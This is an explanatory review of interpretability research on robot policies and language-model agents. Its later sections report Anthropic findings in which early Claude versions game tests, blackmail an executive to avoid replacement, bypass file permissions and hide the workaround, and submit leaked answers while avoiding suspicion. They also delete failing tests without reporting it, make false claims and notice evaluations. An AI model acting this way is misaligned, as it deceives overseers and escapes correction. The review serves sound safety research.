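A vision-language-action model is usually a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, that engineers have trained further on recordings of robots at work. Its input tokens represent patches of the camera images and pieces of the instruction. OpenVLA generates the next movement much as a language model generates words, with one token for each number that specifies the shift along each axis, the rotation, and the gripper's command.

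π0.5 has a separate network, the action expert, which draws on the activations of the vision-language part (the backbone) and outputs a whole sequence of movements. It uses a method called flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe. The training procedure mixes a recorded movement x₁ with random noise x₀,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

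for some t between 0 and 1, and the action expert learns to output x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and shifts it a little in the predicted direction, ten times over, until the noise has become a movement.

### Are most features memorised?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) fitted autoencoders to both policies. They used recordings from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and DROID, a dataset collected from real robots in many places. At each time step, they averaged the activations of all tokens into one list of numbers. They could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled, but most features responded to a single scene or a few similar episodes, as if the policy had memorised them.

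To classify thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to four statistics. For LIBERO it was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature fires, o is how many times it switches on in such an episode, a is its peak strength, and r is the share of the episode it stays on each time. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

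| Policy and data | Features classified | General |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (backbone), LIBERO | 7,175 | 2.6% |
| π0.5 (backbone), DROID | 6,649 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 0.4% |

Swann and colleagues attribute DROID's higher share to its greater variety. That is plausible, but they also used a separate formula for DROID, so the two percentages don't come from the same measure.

The LIBERO formula is biased against features that fire once per episode. If a feature fired exactly once in every episode, the first three terms would add up to −0.51, for a probability of about 38%, so the feature would count as memorised unless it was unusually strong. One real feature marks the robot's starting pose and fires in 73% of LIBERO episodes, yet the formula classifies it as memorised. In DROID, a feature that responds to grasping lids of all kinds was also classified as memorised, because few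 tasks involve lids. Swann and colleagues accept that they have probably undercounted general features. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reused their statistics and added new ones for features that predict the future, to compare seven robot policies.

Some of the general features also affected the robot's behaviour. Strengthening a feature that normally fires when the gripper is above an object made the robot hover there without picking the object up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Swann and colleagues tested each of these two features in three tasks. Many other features with clear meanings had little effect or an unpredictable one.

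### Names that have to hold in new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis). They suspected that averaging the tokens had hidden general features, so they fitted their autoencoder to each token separately. They also used a fixed rule, instead of a person, to name the features.

Before examining any activations, they listed concepts that the simulator could label in every frame. Some describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". They then calculated each feature's precision and recall for each concept.

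If a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, and there are 1,000 such moments, its precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and its recall is 190/1,000 = 0.19. A feature gets a concept's name only if it fires at least 50 times and has a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05 for that concept. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the name of the one with the highest recall.

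The name must then pass the same thresholds in new episodes. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine of the ten tasks in each LIBERO group, using 12 starting layouts per task. They tested the names on eight other layouts and on the tenth task. The firings had to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode.

Depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 action features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names in the new layouts. No individual neuron, random direction, or feature from an untrained copy of OpenVLA passed the test. Shuffling the labels also left no named features. That control matters because almost any feature would have a precision above 0.9 for a concept that is true in 95% of frames.

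The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one emphasises memorised features and the other general ones:

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the autoencoder | All tokens of a time step, averaged | Each token separately |
| Features per layer of OpenVLA | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Recordings | Mostly demonstrations used for training | The policy's own attempts, including failures |
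| Test of generality | Fires repeatedly and in many episodes | Keeps its name in new episodes |

Averaging can destroy information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts when the autoencoder handled each token separately, but in only 3% when it worked on averages. For SmolVLA, a smaller policy, averaging made no difference. However, Grant and colleagues averaged the tokens for the coming movement, whereas most of the tokens that Swann and colleagues averaged were image patches. When they tried an autoencoder on less heavily averaged tokens, its features were harder to interpret.

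The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary kept their names. That is about 0.4%, the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The others may be memorised or may stand for something that wasn't on the list. MIND therefore shows that features with reliable names exist, but not that most features are general. Even the new task is a fairly easy test, because all ten tasks in each of two LIBERO groups share one basic scene, and a feature tied to that scene could still pass.

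### Making the arm move

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiments to steer a real robot arm through its policy's internal features, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used individual neurons rather than autoencoders. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total, and the logit lens shows which words that list promotes. They selected neurons that promote words such as "slow" and held those neurons' activations at a fixed value.

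In simulation, steering neurons for "fast" made OpenVLA's movements 28% larger on average than steering neurons for "slow" did. For the real arm, Häon and colleagues trained a policy, π0-FAST, on recordings of an arm carrying toys at different heights and speeds, with instructions that didn't mention height or speed. Over ten runs for each setting, steering the neurons for "low" produced the lowest paths, and steering those for "slow" produced the slowest movements. Steering the neurons for "high" and "fast" did little, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast. Steering random neurons also had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so only the height test shows that steering changes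 how the arm actually moves.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the movement names they had given to features in OpenVLA by clamping one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. They tested 14 motion concepts, covering seven kinds of movement in up to three groups of unseen tasks, with six to eight starting layouts per group. For 12 of the concepts, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Other features clamped in the same way, and random directions, never raised the share by more than 0.08. The remaining two concepts were both for moving down, and their shares rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54.

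This is strong evidence that these features can control the arm. But Ahmed and colleagues clamped them above the recorded maximum, so the test doesn't show how much they contribute at their normal strength. The 14 concepts didn't include closing the gripper, and the clamped features were all for actions, not for states such as "gripper near the bowl". The explanation of the failed grasp therefore relies on two features that the test didn't cover.

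In π0.5, clamping a feature shifted movement away from the direction associated with it. Clamping a feature that reliably predicted movement in the horizontal direction +x lowered the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping one weakly associated with −x raised that share to 1.00. Probes trained with labels showed the same reversal, so the autoencoder wasn't the cause.

Flow matching suggests a possible reason. The output that the action expert learns can also be written as

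x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − xₜ) / (1 − t)

so the further the half-finished movement xₜ already lies towards +x, the less the expert should add in that direction. A feature that tracks xₜ would predict movement towards +x, but raising it would make the expert add less. Whatever the reason, a name can correctly predict what the robot will do and still give the wrong sign for the feature's effect.

### Replaying another task

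Robot policies often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. Grant and colleagues examined whether such policies aim for an object or repeat a path to its previous position. They recorded activations from the policy π0.5 during one task and inserted them while it performed another task in a different scene. Excluding near-ties, the robot's actions resembled those from the first task more than those from the second in 99.6% of cases. For SmolVLA, the figure was 52.1%.

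The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm. With activations from the other task, the arm carried out that task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so with its activations unchanged, and did so only once in 48 attempts after a random change of equal size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts.

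Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded ones, at every position that represents the coming movement. These layers come just before the output, so replaying their activations is close to replaying the recorded commands, and the new scene can have little effect on the movement. Without the replay, the real arm went to the displaced object. Showing that the policy normally relies on fixed coordinates would require finding them in earlier activations, before the policy has nearly finished computing the movement.

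Their tests with altered instructions are more informative about normal operation. With no instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% in tasks where the scene gives good clues about what to do, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where it doesn't. When told not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99% accuracy, so the policy encodes details of the instruction that it doesn't use.

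### Small changes with large effects

Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions for 10,000 recorded time steps, for example by using synonyms, naming absent objects, or swapping "left" and "right". They measured how much each layer's activations affected the error in the predicted movement, and used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much the activations changed. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs before and after the instructions are changed.

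In GR00T N1.7, a policy developed by NVIDIA, swapping direction words had some of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed the CKA score. The researchers suggest that direction words have very similar representations, so a small shift can greatly change the movement. Another possible explanation is that CKA does not detect when all the values along an axis switch sign. If "left" is +1 and "right" is −1 along some axis, swapping the words turns each value into its opposite. The difference between them is still 2, so the CKA score would not change even though the meaning had reversed. Examining that axis alone would show whether this happened.

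Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effects on movement mainly with attribution patching, a quick approximation based on derivatives. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of real patching for GR00T (0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09), where they also didn't clearly see the same separation. They compared every prediction with the original movement, so the results show that direction words affect the robot, but not that it follows them correctly.

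### Predicting that an attempt will fail

Activations can predict a failure even if nobody knows its cause. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, trained classifiers to predict from OpenVLA's activations whether an attempt would succeed. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Comparing individual moments, they obtained 0.81 with autoencoder features and 0.80 with the raw activations.

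Both figures are inflated because successful attempts end sooner, leaving mostly failures among the later moments. A more useful test is whether the warning comes in time. Rogers and colleagues returned the simulator to earlier moments and let the policy try again. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy succeeded in at most 10% of these retries. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

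The policy doesn't have to represent its own failure for a classifier to predict it. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a classifier that only recognised the task would do better than chance. Rogers and colleagues also found features that were most active in failed attempts and had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing at the time. In one description, the gripper hovered near a pot's handle without moving the pot. They present such descriptions as candidate causes, because the hovering could equally be a symptom of the failure.

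MIND's alarm is meant to detect a failure soon after it begins. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the time it has been on over three recent windows, and how often it has been switching on or off. In 165 new attempts by π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for an alarm based on the raw activations, a difference well within the margin of error. But the named-feature alarm caught more failures (99% against 95%), with fewer false alarms (3% against 6%) and a median delay of 10 steps instead of 25. On a physical robot, the main alarms did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds.

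### From an alarm to an explanation

In its basic form, MIND's alarm is a weighted sum, so its score s splits exactly into one part for each recorded number zⱼ:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

The bars mark averages over successful attempts. For example, the features for "bowl grasped" might have a weight of −2 and be on for an average of 60% of the recent past in successful attempts. If they have stayed off this time, they add −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the score. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short note. The 0.991 for π0.5 came from a different version of the alarm that uses decision trees, so this formula doesn't apply to it.

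Splitting the alarm's evidence among features explains why the alarm went off, which may not be why the robot failed. In one OpenVLA attempt, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. Features for closing the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence. Another 32% came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame and are little help in identifying what went wrong. The notes identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record did so in 16.

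Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that separate some types of failure. The rule for naming features may also contribute. Named features have high precision, so when one fires, its concept is probably present. But a feature needs a recall of only 0.05 to be named, so it may not fire in 95% of the cases where its concept is present. Its failure to fire is then poor evidence that the policy didn't represent the concept, unless other features with the same name fire in those cases. On the physical robot, linear probes could read every concept from the activations, including many that no feature was named for.

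Grant and colleagues come closest to testing an explanation. When they removed the instruction, π0.5 completed only 6% of one group of tasks. Replacing its backbone activations with those from successful attempts raised this to 80%, so these activations were enough to fix most of the failures. However, the researchers had caused the failures themselves, and they replaced far more than a single feature.

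A similar test could show why the robot failed to grasp the bowl. Researchers could return the simulator to just before the gripper closes, as Rogers and colleagues did to find the point of no return, and suppress the gripper-closing features for a few steps. If the policy had closed the gripper too early, the arm should continue to the bowl and grasp it. If the policy had located the bowl incorrectly, the gripper should still close in the wrong place, but later.

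## What do activations add when the agent is a language model?

Agents built on language models usually write out some reasoning before they act, which the game and robot policies did not do. If such an agent deletes the wrong file, its reasoning may explain why. Its activations are useful mainly if they contain relevant information that the reasoning leaves out or contradicts.

### How a language model becomes an agent

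A language model generates text one token at a time. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The model reads the task, a list of possible actions, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It generates some reasoning.
3. It generates an action in a fixed format, such as a command for a computer.
4. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

The observation is therefore a text, and one step of the policy can take thousands of tokens. If s is the text before the reasoning and r is one possible piece of reasoning, the probability of action a is

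π(a|s) = Σᵣ P(r|s) P(a|s, r)

The reasoning r can change the action a, because the model conditions on r when it generates a. But the same network also generates r. Something in s can affect the action without appearing in r, and r can include reasons that had no effect on the action.

### A grid world with misleading keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each step it received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and chose up, down, left or right. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each.

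The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a fixed habit, such as the maze network's tendency to head for the top-right corner.

Other tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure is hard to interpret because few moves were non-optimal and a wrong move has a fair chance of going towards any given square.

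In a third test, the agent could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues also ran the agent on the same grid without the key, but they don't report how often it took the same route, so we can't tell how much of the 67.3% is due to the key. They suspect the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions are another possible cause, since they stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

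### A blurred map and a short plan

To find out what the model encodes about the grid, the researchers recorded activations at the last few tokens before the reasoning and the last few before the answer. These tokens only mark whose turn it is to speak, but the network can use their positions to gather information from the rest of the text.

One probe used these activations and a square's x and y coordinates to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open or outside the grid. A version with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear version classified only 39.1% correctly on those grids, so Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

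The linear probe could hardly have succeeded, though. Its score for each kind of square k has the form

lₖ = wₖ·h + uₖx + vₖy + bₖ

The activations h are the same for every square of a grid, so they can only raise or lower a score equally on all squares. The squares the probe assigns to any one kind must form a single block without dents or holes, so it couldn't label scattered walls correctly even if the activations encoded each wall along its own direction. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

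The larger probe recovered a coarse map of the grid. It usually labelled the squares containing the agent and the goal correctly, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares, and it was less reliable for walls. Its top predictions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids. The study did not test the probe on an untrained copy of the model or with arbitrary labels, so it is unclear how much of this map the probe learned by itself rather than being present in the activations.

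The results changed between the start and the end of the reasoning:

| What the probes predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of square, share correct | 75% | 60% |
| Distance to the goal, average error (probe with a hidden layer) | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
| Distance to the goal, average error (linear probe) | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| Next move, share correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |

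Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from its surroundings towards its next action. The results for the map and the next move fit this. The change for distance is less clear, because after reasoning the probe with a hidden layer explained less of the variance (36%, down from 40%) but its average error also fell. Even if the probe can no longer decode the map at these tokens, the model still has access to it, because the grid is still in the text and later tokens can attend to it.

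For longer plans, the researchers trained a decoder to output ten future moves at once, so that it couldn't build later moves on its earlier guesses. From the activations before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would manage 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. If each move repeats the previous one 70% of the time, guessing one direction five times in a row is right in

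0.25 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6%

of cases. The decoder's result may therefore owe little to a plan. By comparison, the probe for box moves in Sokoban still worked well 50 steps ahead.

Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which the researchers take as evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself. Another possible explanation is that the larger decoders overfitted, since there were only 3,000 training examples.

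### Does the agent act on the decoded map?

An agent may choose a move that is wrong on the real grid because its map of the grid is inaccurate. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers attribute many of the agent's failures to an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

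The reverse comparison is also needed. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% (on the largest grids) and 87% (on the smallest) were right on the real grid. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one, so the decoded map explains the agent's behaviour less well than the real grid does. The researchers note that picking one square each for the agent and the goal discards the probe's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid. But every extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the agent believes. One could correct for this by allowing the same number of candidate squares on the real grid and counting how many moves it then accounts for.

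They also tried patching between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had worked. Patching all layers together changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the action. Almost any network should behave this way, because replacing everything at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid.

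The study shows that the model encodes a rough map, but not that it uses the map at the tokens where the probes read it. The single-layer result doesn't rule out that use, because the network has several copies of the relevant information. After reasoning, one copy may be the text itself, which can name the chosen move and isn't changed by patching. Steering did change many decisions in the similar small grids that Luo, Pan and colleagues studied.

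### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes activation patterns that affect what a language model does. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and contrasted the activations to get a direction, or vector, for each emotion.

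These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice, and only the dose differed between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

The researchers then gave the model coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task was to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for other lists. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed.

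This is a correlation, and the number of failures is an obvious confounder. So the researchers steered the model on similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often.

They did the same in a scenario in which the model runs a company's email. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, whereas the released version rarely does. Again, the "desperate" vector raised the rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. These opposite effects match the vectors' names and are harder to explain as general damage to the network.

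Other vectors had less straightforward effects. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as if it had removed some hesitation. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector also increased blackmail. With a large amount the rate was lower, but the behaviour was no better, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with.

The coding tasks produced the result most relevant to written reasoning. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical. In those cases, someone who read only the text would have missed a cause of the cheating that the researchers had introduced themselves. The experiment doesn't establish whether naturally occurring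 desperation is as well hidden.

### What "desperate" means here

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, and adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. The vectors also apply to any character. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active first when the model read other people's desperate emails and later when it wrote its own response. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. A monitor triggered by the "desperate" vector would therefore also react when the model read a story about a desperate character.

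*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for the comparison with emotions. In people, the neural activity accompanying an emotion varies from case to case, whereas the vectors in Claude are consistent and distinct. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors change the output without doing so. The steering results don't depend on whether the comparison holds, because they would be equally informative if the vector had a number instead of an emotion's name.

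### Features that are active during rule-breaking

Anthropic also examines activations when it assesses new models before release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes trying out sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports much more extensive use of these methods, with examples from early versions of the model.

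In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, these versions took an action they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way around the restriction, and made its workaround erase itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" and concealment were active during the episode.

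In another episode, the instructions barred the model from reading certain records that contained the answer to its task. The model ran a search that was too broad, and it turned up the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, while features for avoiding suspicion were active. The activations add less about the submission, because the model had openly discussed in its reasoning how precise it could plausibly look. They add the most about the search, where the text alone couldn't distinguish an accident from a pretext.

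Anthropic concludes that the model was aware that such actions were deceptive, even where its text left this unclear. That inference needs care. In a third episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned a version that left the setting for the user to add. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking a policy were active, yet a tool that puts activations into words described the model as treating its plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

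All of this evidence is correlational, and Anthropic selected the episodes for their bad behaviour. To judge how strongly a "concealment" feature indicates concealment, we would also need its activity in similar sessions where the model hid nothing. Anthropic's monitoring during training provides a partial comparison. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set, then discarded cases where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The need for the second step shows that activity alone doesn't distinguish deceiving someone from handling a text about deception.

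### What happened when researchers changed the features

For destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic did run interventions. The researchers took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let an early version of the model continue many times with different vectors added. Some vectors stood for emotions and others for character traits:

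| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. Sessions leading up to a destructive action had more activity along positive emotion vectors, and less along the others, than similar sessions in which the model stopped to think. Because the observational and intervention results agree, together they are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

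It also complicates the finding that calm reduced cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and desperation increased it. The models and behaviours differ, and so do the situations, with an impossible task in one case and a risky command in the other. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think. An emotion vector that makes one kind of misbehaviour less likely may not do the same for another.

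Even when a feature's label fits an action and the feature is active during it, amplifying the feature can make the action less likely. In one session, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active when the model searched for login credentials that it hadn't been given. Amplifying the feature moderately made the model search less often, usually because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a small increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely.

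Anthropic's explanation is that the feature brings the risky idea to mind and, at higher levels, also triggers a refusal. Whatever the explanation, we can't tell from a feature's activity during a bad action whether increasing it would make the action more or less likely. Strengthening the "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" features seen in the cover-ups could make cover-ups more likely or less likely.

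### Unwritten thoughts about tests and graders

A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic found signs in the text or the activations that Claude Mythos Preview suspected an evaluation in 7.6% of its turns. In most of those turns, its text didn't mention this. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was about 0.3%. This difference suggests that the method detects something real, but it relies on another trained model to describe the activations, and those descriptions can include invented details.

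The researchers then subtracted vectors related to tests, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly through helping users with harmful requests. Control vectors, made from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones. So representations of being tested probably make an early version of the model behave somewhat better. But this doesn't confirm the 7.6% figure, because a probe built much like these vectors agreed only weakly with the generated descriptions.

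In one case from training, the instructions forbade macros (small automated scripts), but the model used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. In another, the model deleted a test file after its changes broke the test, and didn't mention this in its report. In both cases, the generated descriptions referred to a grader that might check the work, while the written reasoning didn't. Anthropic did not run an intervention to test whether these hidden thoughts affected what the model did.

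Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a systematic search for such mismatches, mostly in sessions of an early snapshot that monitoring had already flagged. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won in its test runs. The model had no means of running code, so the text alone shows that the claim was false. The activations might help distinguish a lie from a mistake, and the description generated from them called the result invented.

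The search also found cases where the model wrote a long debate about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that the choice was made before the debate began. If so, P(a|s, r) would hardly depend on r, and the reasoning would explain little about the action. Researchers could test this without reading activations by replacing the debate with one that reaches the opposite conclusion and checking whether the model still takes the action.

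## Does a feature that tracks a goal mean that the policy has a goal?

In the maze network, 11 channels track the cheese, and writing a false position into one of them often sends the mouse there. Whether this means the policy has the goal of reaching the cheese depends on the definition of "goal". A goal could be whatever assumption best predicts the policy's behaviour, or an inner state that causes the behaviour.

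### Goals as good predictions

The first idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. On this view, even a giant table that listed one move for every maze would have the goal of reaching the cheese if that goal predicted its moves well. The cheese channels therefore do not settle whether the policy has this goal, though they may help us predict what it will do in a maze that nobody has tried.

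MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it seeks a certain outcome than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from an imaginary agent that prefers outcomes with a higher utility U but sometimes makes mistakes:

π_β(a|s) = exp(β·U(a,s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′,s))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the imaginary agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. For one decision between n actions, the score is

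MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ]

where the average covers the situations the real policy meets and the actions it takes. For a whole episode, one adds up the terms for all the decisions, and U also has to count later outcomes.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

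1. The imaginary agent predicts the mouse best when it also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which happens at β = log 2.
2. Its average log probability for the mouse's actions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. For random guessing, the figure is log ½ = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if one wants to separate seeking from avoiding.

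We can roughly apply this to the maze network by treating the fork between the cheese and the corner as a single decision. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, which gives a score of only 0.09. A utility that made cheese worth more near the corner would predict the mouse better, so on this view it would describe the goal better than "cheese" does.

The score depends on the situations in which one measures it. A mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the left, but 0 if the cheese is equally often on the right. The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the measure is little help in determining whether a language model has the goal of writing the text it writes.

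In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. The score of the best policy for reaching the target fell, because more policies could now succeed. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the policy. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the one they had set predicted its behavior better.

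"Measuring Goal-Directedness" describes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of evidence and notes that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. It also suggests that looking inside a network could help identify which outcomes the network seeks and whether it would still seek them in new conditions. So even researchers who start from Dennett's view can use internal features, although the final test is still how well they can predict the policy's behaviour.

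### Goals as inner causes

On the second view, a goal is part of what produces the action, so the giant table would have no goal if nothing in it played that role. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) connects research on network internals with this view and cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that people's reasons cause their actions.

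However, Davidson also asked how someone could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains. One can therefore believe that goals are inner causes and still rely on behaviour to find out what they are. David Lewis, another philosopher, allowed someone interpreting a person to use all the physical facts about them.

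Chalmers argues that interpretability research needs to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Finding a concept isn't enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake happening may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or merely be considering what would follow if one did.

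For the maze network, the proposition might be "the mouse is at the cheese". The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, not that the mouse is there. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an inner state represents, based on what information it carries and how the system uses it. The channels do well on both, as an accurate belief about the cheese would. He gives a more specific rule for desire, which is roughly that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

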